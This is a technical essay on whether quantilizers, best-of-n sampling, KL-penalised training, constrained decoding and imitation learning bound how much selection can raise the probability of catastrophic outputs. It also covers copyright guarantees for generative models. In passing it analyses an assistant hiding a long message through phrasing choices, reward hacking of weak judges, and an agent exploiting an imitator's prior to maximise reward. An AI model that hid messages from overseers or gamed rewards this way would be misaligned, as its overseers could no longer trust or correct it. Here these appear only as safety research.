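Jermyn's main objection is that a quantilizer becomes more dangerous as it becomes more powerful. When q is near 1, it behaves like an ordinary person, who is unlikely to take over the world but also unlikely to solve quantum chemistry. When q is very small, it selects outputs far from the behaviour that made the base distribution trustworthy. A commenter replied that quantilizers are meant to be safer than other kinds of AI when the base distribution is safe and mild filtering is enough, not to make generative models safer.

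Lowering q raises both the proxy score and the largest possible hidden harm, but not necessarily at the same rate. In the example with evenly spread scores, lowering q from 1 to 0.1 adds 45 points of proxy score, and lowering it from 0.1 to 0.01 adds only 4.5, yet each step multiplies the largest possible hidden harm by ten. Mild selection is therefore a much better tradeoff than strict selection in this example. If the best outputs were far better than the good ones, stricter selection might be worth the risk.

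Jermyn also objects to the amount of computing required, since a thousand draws give only about 10 bits of selection. He suspects that developers would gain more from larger models. A commenter suggested training a second model on the filtered outputs, so that developers would need to filter only once. Another described feeding a model's outputs back into its training data, so that its standard for good work gradually improves. Jermyn was not reassured, because a gradual path could still lead from an average human to a dangerous AI. The 1/q bound supports his caution, because the factors from successive rounds of selection multiply.

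Another objection is that a q-quantilizer is nearly equivalent to an optimizer that can use only log2(1/q) bits to specify its strategy. If the base distribution consists of random computer programs, a given 10-bit program turns up about once in 1,024 draws, so a quantilizer that accepts about one program in 1,000 does about as well as the best 10-bit program. Conversely, an optimizer could number a long list of random programs in advance. A program from the top thousandth would probably appear among the first few thousand, so the optimizer could specify it by number in little more than 10 bits. If this objection is right, quantilizing would be no safer than restricting how much an optimizer can output.

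The equivalence is a serious problem for random programs, because short programs are common, including harmful ones. If a catastrophic program takes 10 bits, its base probability is about one in 1,000, and selecting the top thousandth could make it certain. If the base distribution instead faithfully imitates humans, 10 bits of selection pick from about 1,000 human plans. A catastrophe that humans would cause once in a billion plans can then occur at most about once in a million. The guarantee depends on catastrophe being rare among human plans, because the bound on the density ratio only limits how much selection can raise its probability.

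The bound also depends on whether the developer quantilizes whole plans or individual decisions. If an AI quantilizes a complete plan with q = 0.1, no plan becomes more than ten times as likely. If it quantilizes each of twenty successive decisions, a particular sequence of decisions can become 10^20 times as likely. Total expected harm can still rise only tenfold if each decision causes its own separate harm, but it can rise far more if the harm comes from the combination of decisions. For example, an assistant that picks between two equally common phrasings in each sentence could hide a 1,000-bit message in 1,000 sentences, even though no phrasing becomes more than twice as likely.

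### Training a quantilizer

A developer can quantilize by drawing many outputs and keeping a good one, but this is too slow when q is tiny. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective* describes how to train a quantilizer instead. The training objective is the average score minus γ times a Rényi divergence from the base distribution, where γ sets the penalty's strength. The best distribution is a quantilizer if the penalty uses the max-divergence. With the KL divergence, it is instead proportional to P(x)e^(U(x)/γ), which can raise the probability of some outputs much more than others.

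In practice the developer would have to estimate the max-divergence from samples, and samples can miss the rare outputs that matter most. The post also describes a case in which the bound can keep an AI from doing a task it is able to do. Suppose a human and an AI can both solve a Sudoku, but the AI can't do it the way a human does. An AI that imitates the human will then rarely fill in the grid correctly, and a quantilizer built on that imitator will rarely do so either, unless q is very small. A penalty on a lower-order divergence would allow the AI to solve the puzzle, but possibly by methods that no human would use.

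Nobody seems to have a standard method for training a quantilizer. An author replying to a comment on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation, called this an open problem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design engineers could build.

### Near access-freeness

Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, apply the same kind of bound to copyright infringement. A generative model can memorize a copyrighted work and reproduce it for a user who has no way to know its source. To prove infringement under United States law, the copyright holder must show both that the defendant had access to the work and that the result is substantially similar to it, so two poets who independently write the same poem don't infringe each other's copyright.

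The definition therefore compares the model with a safe model that had no access to the work. A model is k-near access-free if, for every prompt and every copyrighted work in its training data, its divergence from the safe model for that work is at most k bits. The developer can choose either max-divergence or KL divergence. The safe model is the base distribution, the released model is the altered distribution, and the catastrophe C is an output substantially similar to the work.

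Because training a separate safe model for every work would be impractical, Vyas and colleagues split the training data into two parts, with each work in only one part, and train a model on each. For any given work, at least one model was not trained on it. In the max-divergence version, the combined model gives each output a probability proportional to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for it. These smaller probabilities add up to 1 − d, where d is the total variation distance between the two models, so the combined model makes no output more than 1/(1 − d) times as likely as either model does.

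This is also a form of conditioning. To sample from the combined model, a developer could draw an output from either model and accept it with probability equal to the smaller of the two models' probabilities for that output, divided by the probability under the model it was drawn from. The overall pass rate p is 1 − d, so the limit on the density ratio is the 1/p bound. If d is one half, the pass rate is also one half and k is at most 1 bit. A work that the safe model would write once in a billion attempts then appears at most twice in a billion attempts from the combined model.

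In a demonstration with small images, Vyas and colleagues added many copies of two pictures to the data, each picture in a different part. The model trained on each part reproduced the picture in that part but not the other one. A variant of the combination, which also used a model trained on all the data, gave strong protection for both pictures.

### The two bounds compared

Vyas and colleagues prove an event bound for each divergence. If the max-divergence is at most k bits, then for any event C

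Q(C) ≤ 2^k P(C).

The proof adds up the inequality Q(x) ≤ 2^k P(x) over the outputs in C. With k = log2(1/p), this is the 1/p bound.

For KL divergence they need an extra assumption, since a KL budget alone can let a rare event become common. They assume that the logarithm of the density ratio is concentrated, meaning that for outputs drawn from Q it falls within a fraction w of its average except with probability δ. If the KL divergence is at most k bits, then

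Q(C) ≤ 2^((1+w)k) P(C) + δ.

This follows from splitting the outputs in C into two groups by density ratio. Those with a ratio of at most 2^((1+w)k) have a total probability under Q of at most 2^((1+w)k) P(C). The rest have larger ratios, and Q is assumed to produce such outputs with probability at most δ.

Suppose the KL divergence is 10 bits, about the same as the budget of 6.9 nats in the running example, and a catastrophe has a base probability of one in a billion. If w is 0.1 and δ is one in a million, the bound is 2,048 in a billion plus one in a million, or about three in a million. Without the concentration assumption, the same budget allowed a probability of 36.5%. In that worst case, the log ratio is about 19.7 nats for catastrophic plans and slightly negative for the others, so it isn't concentrated around its average of 6.9. Covering both values with δ = 0 requires a w of about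 1.85, which makes the bound 36.5% again. Under exact conditioning, the log ratio is the same for every output, so w and δ are both zero and the bound equals the 1/p bound.

Because the KL guarantee adds δ to its bound, the bound can't fall below δ, even if the catastrophe is practically impossible under the base distribution. But a developer can estimate δ without having to recognize a catastrophe, by sampling from the altered model and computing each output's probability under both models. To show with 95% confidence that δ is below one in a million, the developer would need about three million samples, all with log ratios within the allowed range.

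Vyas and colleagues compare the max-divergence bound to pure differential privacy and the KL bound to approximate differential privacy. Differential privacy is a standard limit on how much one person's data can affect a computation. Under the pure version with parameter ε, adding or removing one record makes no result more than e^ε times as likely. The approximate version also allows an excess probability of δ, so a result that is impossible without someone's record can occur with probability δ when it is included.

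But the definitions protect different things. Differential privacy usually applies to the trained model, so a model that stored its entire training set would violate it. Near access-freeness applies only to outputs, so the same model could satisfy it by never reproducing what it stored. Vyas and colleagues also argue that leaking a few bits can seriously harm someone's privacy but is unlikely to infringe copyright, which requires a minimum amount of original expression. Differentially private training usually needs added randomness, but their method can use any training algorithm without adding randomness.

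### Verbatim copying by models that satisfy the definition

Aloni Cohen (2026), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, proves that near access-free models can still reproduce their training data word for word. In one of his constructions, which targets the combined model, the training algorithm indexes every work by a description of its ideas, which copyright doesn't protect. Someone who types "advice in rhyme for proceeding in life", with a few more details, could then receive the complete text of *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* by Dr. Seuss.

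The model whose data included the book returns it with certainty for this prompt. The other model behaves normally and would write the exact text with a minuscule probability, say 10^(−300). The book is then the only output that both models can produce, so the combined model always returns it. This is consistent with the 1/p bound, because the two models hardly overlap on this prompt and the pass rate is also 10^(−300), too low for the bound to be useful. The proven value of k varies with the prompt and is about 1,000 bits here. In a variant that fixes k in advance, Cohen finds that the same construction can make the model run forever without producing an output.

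Cohen's other construction satisfies the definition with a fixed k, as small as the developer likes. Its safe model is random noise, which is allowed because coin tosses have no access to anything. For k = 1, the model could answer the prompt "1" with the first bit of the training data, the prompt "2" with the second bit, and so on. Each answer is at most twice as likely as it would be from a fair coin, so the model is 1-near access-free, but a user who asks enough questions recovers the whole dataset. For smaller k, the model gives the correct bit only slightly more often than a coin would, so the user has to repeat each question. Cohen proves that the number of questions grows only polynomially with the size of the data and with 1/k.

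Like the assistant with the hidden message, this model has a small density ratio for each output but an enormous one for the whole sequence. A text of 1,000 bits has probability 2^(−1,000) under coin tosses, but the user can get it from this model with certainty. The comparison with a safe baseline therefore has to cover everything a user might do with the model, not just a single answer.

The baseline also has to make copying unlikely for the prompts that people use. Vyas and colleagues discuss a user who pastes a copyrighted text into the prompt and asks the model to print it. The safe model would comply too, so the ratio is close to 1 and the definition holds despite the copying. They consider this reasonable, because the user supplied the text. Cohen reports that Katherine Lee, A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann object to the whole approach on legal grounds, because someone who copied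 a work can't defend themselves by showing that they would otherwise have copied it from somewhere else.

Cohen's counterexamples show that near access-freeness cannot serve as a general guarantee, but they use training algorithms that he designed to fail. He doesn't claim that the definition is useless in practice, and it does protect against a single prompt that is independent of the training data.

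### A bound for the whole interaction

Cohen's alternative compares what a user produces using the real model to what the same user would produce in a "clean room", using a model trained without the work or anything derived from it. The comparison covers all of the user's prompts and their own contribution to the finished text. A user is β-blameless if their probability of copying in the clean room is at most β. The training method must keep the probability of copying with the real model below some limit κ for every such user.

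Differentially private training can provide this guarantee if each copyrighted work influences at most one item in the training data. Removing that item changes the probability that training produces any given model by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from the δ term. The user's later interactions depend on the training data only through the model, so the same factor applies to any number of prompts. Summing over the N copyrighted works in the data gives an approximate limit on copying of κ = e^ε β N.

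With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, the factor e^ε N is about 30 million, so a user who accepts a 10% risk of copying would need a clean-room risk of about three in a billion. Cohen's figure is about one in a million, which seems to leave out the factor e^5. He guesses that a conscientious user could achieve a clean-room risk between one in a million and one in a billion, and considers the result mostly theoretical because the limit grows with the number of works. Removing duplicates thoroughly enough is also difficult, because the guarantee holds only if no more than one item draws on a given work, and a popular work may survive in thousands of quotations, adaptations and parodies.

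## Does the 1/p bound hold for best-of-n sampling and KL-penalised training?

The 1/p bound applies to exact conditioning, but developers often use procedures that only resemble it. They stop resampling after a fixed number of tries, keep the best of n outputs, or train the model to earn a reward while penalising its KL divergence from the base model. Any method that picks one of n complete outputs makes an event at most n times as likely. The 1/p bound holds for KL-penalised training if the reward is pass or fail and training reaches its optimum, but there is no such limit if the reward is unbounded.

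The procedures in this table all have a KL divergence between 3.7 and 6.9 nats, but their largest density ratios differ enormously.

| Procedure | KL divergence in nats | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on a one-in-1,000 test | 6.9 | 1,000 |
| The same test with at most 1,000 tries | 3.7 | 632 |
| Best of 1,000 outputs | 5.9 | 1,000 |
| Best of 4 for each of ten passages | At most 6.4 | 1,048,576 |
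| KL-penalised training on the one-in-1,000 test (β = 0.1) | 6.4 | 957 |
| KL-penalised training on a normally distributed reward (β = 0.27) | 6.9 | No limit |

### Rejection sampling with a limit on tries

Plain rejection sampling can run for a very long time, so a developer might allow at most m drafts per request. The earlier sum for the probability of returning a passing output x then stops after m terms, at P(x) × (1 + (1 − p) + … + (1 − p)^(m−1)), so the density ratio of x is

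(1 − (1 − p)^m)/p.

The numerator is at most 1, so the ratio is at most 1/p. It is also at most m, because the sum has m terms and none exceeds 1. For the developer's one-in-1,000 test, a limit of ten drafts gives a ratio of 9.96 and a limit of 1,000 drafts gives 632.

These ratios are per request. With a limit of ten drafts, 99% of requests end without a passing plan, and among the plans that do pass, a catastrophe can still be 1,000 times as common as in the base model. Repeating failed requests until one succeeds is equivalent to ordinary conditioning. The limit is most useful for prompts with very low pass rates. If only one answer in a million passes, a limit of 1,000 drafts caps the increase in risk per request at a factor of a thousand instead of a million.

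The developer could also return the last draft when every draft fails. With 1,000 drafts, 63% of the returned plans then pass, and the distribution of returned plans is the mixture known as Jeffrey conditioning. Its KL divergence from the original model is 3.7 nats, the smallest possible for that pass rate.

### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose that no two outputs have the same score, and let F(x) be the share of the base distribution that ranks below x. To return x, the procedure has to draw it in one of n positions and fill the other n − 1 positions with lower-ranked outputs. If x is rare enough that we can ignore the chance of drawing it twice, this has probability n × P(x) × F(x)^(n−1). The density ratio is therefore

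n × F(x)^(n−1),

which is at most n because F(x) is at most 1. The limit also holds for common outputs. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of x as (F(x) + P(x))^n − F(x)^n, which never exceeds n × P(x).

The counting argument behind the 1/p bound also limits the probability of catastrophe in best-of-n sampling. If each of n drafts has probability c of being catastrophic, the expected number of catastrophic drafts is nc, so the probability of returning one is at most nc. With 1,000 drafts and a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe per draft, the limit is one in a million, the same as for the developer's test.

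Conditioning on the top thousandth makes every output above the cutoff 1,000 times as likely and removes the rest. Best-of-1,000 makes outputs at the very top almost 1,000 times as likely, those at the cutoff 368 times as likely, and those at the 99th percentile about a twentieth as likely. It returns an output below the cutoff 37% of the time.

Best-of-n sampling has a softer cutoff than conditioning on the top 1/n of outputs, which lowers the KL divergence by about one nat. The divergence is the average of ln n + (n − 1) ln F(x) over the returned outputs, where F(x) is the rank of output x under the base distribution, scaled from 0 to 1. Ranks of base samples are spread evenly over that range, and the highest of n such ranks has an average logarithm of −1/n. The divergence is therefore ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 nats for n = 1,000, compared with 6.9 for conditioning on the top thousandth.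 Taking the exponential of the divergence understates the worst-case factor, giving 368 when the true factor is 1,000.

Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability, with a higher reward for 1. Best-of-n can at most double the probability of 1, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula grows without limit and gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000.

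The formula fails here because the same output appears many times among the drafts. If no output has a base probability above δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For 1,000 drafts of a long text, with δ at one in a billion, this bound is 0.002 nats. The formula can be badly wrong for yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions.

The density ratio depends only on an output's rank, so it is fairly easy to measure. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) estimates it using samples from the base model alone, though the simplest estimate is biased when the sample is small. A developer can therefore bound the probability of a catastrophe without observing one.

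### More drafts and more reward hacking

Raising n loosens the limit on the density ratio, so errors in the score can do more damage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) found in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that accuracy on grade-school maths problems first rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores kept rising. The extra drafts more and more often included wrong answers that the reward model scored too highly.

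They also prove a limit on every method that selects outputs by sampling and scoring. Let C be the average density ratio of a better distribution that the developer hopes to match, and let ε be the root-mean-square error of the reward model on ordinary outputs. In the worst case, the developer falls short of that distribution's average true reward by at least (1/4)√C × ε. For a distribution conditioned on a one-in-1,000 test, C is 1,000, so an ε of 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, gives a worst-case shortfall of at least about 0.08. To stop quality from falling as n grows, they propose a form of rejection sampling that penalises the chi-squared divergence, and in their experiments its accuracy did not decline with more drafts.

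Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measure how often people would prefer the selected output to an ordinary one. They find that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is close to the best possible method by this measure. Part of their proof uses the limit on the density ratio. If the reward model misjudges one in 10,000 comparisons between ordinary outputs, it misjudges at most one in ten comparisons between a best-of-1,000 output and an ordinary one.

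Sriraman and Block's remedy for reward hacking is to draw N drafts and return a random one from the best N/M. With 10,000 drafts and M = 1,000, the developer picks at random from the ten best. Each draft has at most a one-in-ten chance of selection, so no output becomes more than 1,000 times as likely as it was in a single draw, whereas best-of-10,000 allows a factor of 10,000. As N grows, the procedure approaches conditioning on the top 1/M, which makes it a practical way to build a quantilizer. However, they expect ordinary best-of-n to remain more popular where developers can tune n.

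The limit of n on how much more likely an output can become assumes that the developer selects among complete outputs. Blockwise best-of-n instead selects the best of several candidates for each passage before writing the next. Beirami and colleagues note that it generally achieves similar results with about a tenth as many candidates. But the factors for each passage multiply, so with four candidates for each of ten passages, a text can become 4^10, or about a million, times as likely. Each passage adds at most ln 4 − 3/4 = 0.64 nats of KL divergence, for a total of 6.4. This is about half a nat more than for best-of-1,000, but the worst-case factor is about a thousand times larger.

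### The optimum of KL-penalised training

KL-penalised training looks for the distribution Q that maximises

E_Q[r(x)] − β KL(Q||P),

where r(x) is the reward for output x and β sets the strength of the penalty. Let Z be the average of e^(r(x)/β) under the base distribution, and let Q*(x) = P(x)e^(r(x)/β)/Z. Substituting Q* into the objective turns it into β ln Z − β KL(Q||Q*). A KL divergence is never negative, so Q* is the optimum, and its density ratio is e^(r(x)/β)/Z.

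If the reward is 1 for outputs that pass a test and 0 for the rest, the ratio for passing outputs is

e^(1/β)/(1 − p + p e^(1/β)).

The denominator is at least p e^(1/β), so the ratio can't exceed 1/p. The denominator is also at least 1, so the ratio can't exceed e^(1/β). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), which compares training with best-of-n for image models, expresses the same result in log-odds. At the optimum, training adds exactly 1/β to the log-odds of passing. The odds of passing the developer's test start at 1 to 999. With β = 0.1, training multiplies them by e^10, or about 22,000, raising them to about 22 to 1.

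| β | Pass rate at the optimum | Largest density ratio | KL divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% | 2.7 | 0.001 |
| 0.2 | 12.9% | 129 | 0.51 |
| 0.1 | 95.7% | 957 | 6.43 |
| 0.04 | All but 1 in 72 million | 1,000 | 6.91 |

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives β = 0.04 as a typical KL coefficient when a program can check the answers, and describes β = 1 as far above the usual range. At 0.04, the optimum is nearly the same as conditioning on a correct answer. The comparison is only approximate because many training algorithms rescale the reward.

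Graded rewards are more dangerous because the optimum gives more weight to an output the higher its score. If rewards range from 0 to R, the density ratio can reach e^(R/β), which is 72 billion for R = 1 and β = 0.04. The ratio has no upper limit if rewards are unbounded.

Suppose that plans' rewards follow a standard normal distribution. The optimum is then another normal distribution, with its mean raised by 1/β and a KL divergence of 1/(2β²). With β = 0.27, the mean rises by 3.7 standard deviations and the divergence is 6.9 nats, the same as for the developer's test. Suppose also that the one-in-a-billion catastrophic plans are those with the highest rewards, at least about six standard deviations above average. Under the optimum, they make up 1.1% of all plans. Conditioning on the top thousandth has the same divergence but would raise their share only to one in a million. The example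 requires only that the reward model give its highest scores to the catastrophic plans, not that rewards be heavy-tailed or that the distribution be chosen adversarially.

### How close a real system gets to the optimum

Soft best-of-n approximates the KL-penalised optimum by drawing n outputs and returning one at random, choosing output x with probability proportional to e^(r(x)/λ). It behaves like best-of-n when λ is low and like the base model when λ is high. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that the distribution of soft best-of-n approaches the optimum with β = λ, and that the divergence between the two shrinks in proportion to 1/n. For rewards between 0 and 1, λ = 0.2 and n = 1,000, the divergence is at most 0.037 nats.

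Soft best-of-n also bounds the density ratio. A draft's weight is at most e^(1/λ), and the other n − 1 drafts each have a weight of at least 1, so the ratio is at most n e^(1/λ)/(e^(1/λ) + n − 1), which is 129 in this example. This bound never exceeds n or e^(1/λ), so a developer can choose λ to get a stricter guarantee than best-of-n provides.

Training offers no such guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, points out that nobody computes the exact optimum for a large language model, since that would require enumerating every response. Standard algorithms instead sample responses and adjust the network step by step. In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Thonet and colleagues prove that even unlimited training can't always make a network reproduce the conditioned distribution exactly. Their proof, like Pachet and Roy's,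 uses a model that writes proposed solutions to hard puzzles. A network that did reproduce the distribution could quickly determine which puzzles have solutions, and mathematicians widely believe no fast method can do this. Fine-tuning also never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so it can't guarantee that every output passes.

Kim and colleagues therefore train a network to approximate the conditioned distribution, then use rejection sampling to discard outputs that don't meet the condition. In one experiment, the small language model Gemma-2B had to include the word "amazing" in a 30-token text. Training raised the acceptance rate from 0.23% to 41.6%, which reduced the average number of drafts needed from 435 to about 2.4. In another, a model had to give a happy ending to a story with a sad beginning, and training raised the rate from 0.5% to 30.6%. Prompting the model to use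 the word "amazing" also raised the acceptance rate, but the texts became less varied and the word tended to appear near the start.

Their training minimises a divergence averaged over outputs of the exact conditioned distribution, rather than over outputs of the trained system. This protects variety but does little to stop rare outputs from becoming common. Suppose the final system samples from the conditioned distribution 99% of the time and produces one particular catastrophic plan that passes the test the other 1%. That divergence would be at most about 0.01 nats.

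Measuring KL(Q||P) from a trained model's outputs doesn't solve this problem. In the earlier example with β = 0.1, the theoretical optimum has a divergence of 6.43 nats and a largest ratio of 957. A trained network could have almost the same measured divergence but produce the one-in-a-billion catastrophe once in 10,000 outputs, which is a ratio of 100,000. The catastrophe adds only about 0.001 nats to the divergence, and a sample of 1,000 outputs would probably not include it.

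Common training algorithms also clip a probability ratio, but this does not provide the missing guarantee. *DeepTool* (2026), for example, clips the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. The ratio is for a single token, and it compares the current model with the one that generated the latest training samples, which changes as training continues. Even one update that made every token of a 1,000-token text 20% more likely would make the whole text about 10^79 times as likely.

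### Enforcing a constraint during decoding

Token masking can exceed the 1/p bound. Each time it removes forbidden tokens, it divides the remaining probabilities by their total, so a finished text's density ratio is 1 divided by the product of these totals. The ratio averages exactly 1/p over the base model's valid texts, as with conditioning, but individual texts can have much larger ratios. In the earlier example with the openings "a" and "b", the average ratio is 2 and the largest is 100.

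*The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives another example, in which a grammar allows 17 equally likely strings and masking makes their probabilities unequal. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that, with masking, a model can also repeat itself forever without finishing a valid program. This happens more often with smaller models.

*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) trains a classifier to predict the probability that the base model would finish the current text safely, then removes every token that would lower this probability below a threshold c. If the predictions are exact and some token always remains, each output is safe with probability at least c, and filtering never makes the model less safe on average.

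They also limit how often the filter interferes with safe texts. If 95% of the base model's answers to every prompt are safe, a threshold of 0.5 affects at most 5.3% of the safe answers, and a threshold of 0.8 affects at most 21%. In their experiments, the method had a better tradeoff between safety, helpfulness and similarity to the base model than competing methods. But none of the guarantees limits the density ratio, so a catastrophic text that the classifier misclassifies as safe could become more likely at every step where the filter removes alternatives to it.

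### Do developers still use a KL penalty?

Recent papers disagree about whether to use a KL penalty when training reasoning models. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) reports that the penalty is still standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback, but that some researchers now argue against any KL penalty for reasoning models, where developers usually reward answers that a program can verify. These researchers want the model to explore more freely, and dropping the penalty also saves the memory needed for a copy of the base model.

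DeepSeek-R1, an influential 2025 reasoning model, was trained with a KL penalty. Its training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model in the GRPO objective. *iGRPO* (2026) and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) keep such a penalty, while *DeepTool* sets its coefficient to zero. *Aryabhata 2* (2026) omits the penalty because the model and its reference copy together wouldn't fit in the memory of two processors.

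In experiments, KL penalties have had both benefits and drawbacks. In *PrAg-PO* (2026), a penalty coefficient of 0.04 delayed training collapse but gave substantially lower accuracy than the paper's own method. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found that when rewards were rare, GRPO got worse over time without a penalty. But the penalty it used compared the model with a recent version of itself, which stabilises training without keeping the model near its starting point. *ARMOR* (2026) found that a stronger penalty sharply reduced KL(Q||P) but reduced KL(P||Q) much more slowly, because the model still stopped using many of the base model's ways of reasoning.

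A KL penalty may also fail to stop reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to satisfy a weaker judge model and checked the results with a stronger one. It repeated the training without a penalty and with four penalty coefficients from 0.001 to 0.1, and the trained models exploited the weaker judge in similar ways every time.

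Without the penalty, there is no longer the same reason to expect a bounded density ratio. With a pass/fail reward and no penalty, every distribution that always passes earns the same reward, including one that always returns the same catastrophic output, if that output passes. The starting point and the training algorithm determine which distribution the model learns. In the theoretical analysis of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), training without a penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most likely at the start. If two valid strategies have base probabilities of 15% and 5%, conditioning makes both five times as likely, but collapse makes the first 6.7 times as likely and eliminates the second.

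Most of these experiments use small or openly available models, so they are weak evidence about how leading companies train their largest ones. Even if a company uses a KL penalty, the coefficient alone wouldn't bound the density ratio.

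## Does the 1/p bound hold when the model only approximates the human?

The 1/p bound holds for an imitator as for any model, but the factor of 1/p multiplies the imitator's probability of catastrophe, M(C), not the human's, H(C). In the running example, human engineers write a catastrophic plan once in a billion attempts. The developer can conclude that at most one selected plan in a million is catastrophic only if the imitator's rate is equally low. Training on human plans doesn't establish this, because an imitator can predict human plans almost perfectly and still produce catastrophic ones millions of times as often as humans do.

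### What a small training error allows

Training adjusts an imitator M to give high probability to text that humans wrote. Its average loss on that text is the entropy of the human distribution H, which no imitator can reduce, plus KL(H||M). Let ε be this divergence for complete outputs. It averages over human outputs, so ε is not very sensitive to things the imitator does and humans don't.

To find the largest M(C) that a given ε allows, we can again ignore everything about a plan except whether it is catastrophic. With h for H(C) and m for M(C), this gives

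h ln(h/m) + (1 − h) ln((1 − h)/(1 − m)) ≤ ε.

If the human never writes a catastrophic plan, the first term is zero and the second is −ln(1 − m), so

M(C) ≤ 1 − e^(−ε).

An imitator reaches this limit if it copies the human exactly with probability e^(−ε) and otherwise writes a catastrophic plan. With ε = 0.01, it writes catastrophic plans 0.995% of the time. The limit is almost the same if the human writes them at a rate of one in a billion instead of zero, so the imitator could be almost ten million times as likely as the human to write one. The error can add roughly ε to the probability of catastrophe, however small the human's probability is.

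The next table assumes that H(C) is zero, outputs are 1,000 tokens long, and one in 1,000 of the imitator's plans passes the developer's test.

| Total error ε in nats | Error per token | Largest M(C) | Largest share of selected plans that are catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000000001 | 10^(−12) | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 0.00001 | 10^(−8) | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 0.001 | 10^(−6) | 0.1% | Almost 100% |
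| 0.01 | 10^(−5) | 1% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 63% | 100% |

If ε = 0.01 and the test passes 1% of plans, M(C)/p can be as high as 99.5%, so the bound guarantees almost nothing. An error of 0.001 nats per token means that the imitator gives the human's actual next token about 0.1% too little probability on average. Over 1,000 tokens, this small error adds up to one nat, which allows M(C) to be as high as 0.63. The developer usually can't measure ε directly, because the loss also includes the entropy of human writing, which nobody knows exactly.

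These are worst cases. A developer who sampled from an imitator with an M(C) of 63%, or even 1%, would soon notice. But a low training loss can't rule out such an imitator, so the evidence that M(C) is small has to come from something other than the loss.

### Conditioning magnifies the imitation error

A developer who keeps only plans in A hopes to get the plans that a human would have written on an exceptional day, which follow H_A. The imitator supplies M_A instead. The formula for guaranteeing an event part of the time shows how different these can be. With H and M in place of Q and P, it splits ε into a term for the two pass rates, a term for differences among failing plans, and H(A) × KL(H_A||M_A). None of these is negative, so

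KL(H_A||M_A) ≤ ε/H(A).

Conditioning therefore multiplies the imitation error by at most 1/H(A), where H(A) is the human's pass rate. If one in 1,000 of the human's plans passes, an error of 0.001 nats over all plans can become an error of one nat over the passing ones. By the earlier limit, up to 63% of the selected plans could then be catastrophic, even if none of the human's plans are.

An imitator can reach this limit. Suppose it matches the human perfectly on failing plans and has the same pass rate, but 63% of its passing plans are catastrophic. Its total error is only 0.001 nats, because passing plans make up a thousandth of the training data and mistakes on them barely affect the loss. As the test gets stricter, the training loss becomes a worse measure of the outputs the developer will use.

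Training only on human plans that pass would avoid the magnification, since the loss would then measure KL(H_A||M_A) directly. Carey built his quantilizers this way, but it leaves little data to train on. In pinball, the top 1% consisted of four games.

If no human has ever written a plan that passes, as when a developer asks for work beyond anything humans have done, H(A) is zero and the bound no longer applies. Every accepted plan is then an imitation error. The training loss still limits such plans to 1 − e^(−ε) of all drafts, but it doesn't limit what share of them are catastrophic.

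### Why an imitator keeps dangerous possibilities open

In *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, Cohen and colleagues study a developer who trains an agent to earn reward while limiting its KL divergence from an imitator of a human. The developer wants the agent to stay close to the human, but KL divergence doesn't obey the triangle inequality, so two distributions can both be close to a third even when one has infinite divergence from the other. In the earlier button example, suppose the imitator and the agent both press the button 0.5% of the time. The agent's divergence from the imitator is zero and the human's divergence from the imitator is 0.005 nats, but the agent's divergence from the human is infinite because the human never presses the button.

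Their main theorem explains why a good imitator would assign some probability to actions that the human would never take. The imitator in the theorem is Bayesian, so it averages the predictions of many hypotheses about how the human behaves, weighted by how plausible each hypothesis is. The hypotheses are all possible computer programs, and a program n bits long starts with a weight of 2^(−n), so simpler hypotheses start with more weight. This idealised method is called Solomonoff induction.

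Suppose an event E happens for the first time. By the theorem, some policy can then get as close as we like to the highest achievable reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays below about Δ bits. Δ is a small constant plus the lengths of three programs: one that defines the reward, one that recognises E, and one that computes a number that depends on the target reward and the history so far.

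For any hypothesis about the human, the proof constructs a second hypothesis that copies the first until E happens, then searches for a policy that earns near-maximal reward and follows it. The second hypothesis needs at most Δ extra bits, so it starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the first. Since E had never happened, the two made identical predictions about all the training data, so no amount of that data could change their relative weights. Applying this construction to every hypothesis shows that the imitator gives at least 2^(−Δ) of its total weight to the prediction that the human will start maximising reward once E happens.

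The agent can follow that prediction and ignore the rest. From then on, no sequence of its actions is more than 2^Δ times as likely as under the imitator, which keeps the divergence below Δ bits. Replacing the KL budget with a limit on the density ratio would therefore not solve the problem. If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would have about a one-in-a-million chance of switching to reward maximisation by itself, and conditioning on a one-in-a-million event could make the switch certain. The 1/p bound would still be correct, but M(C) would be far too large for the bound to help.

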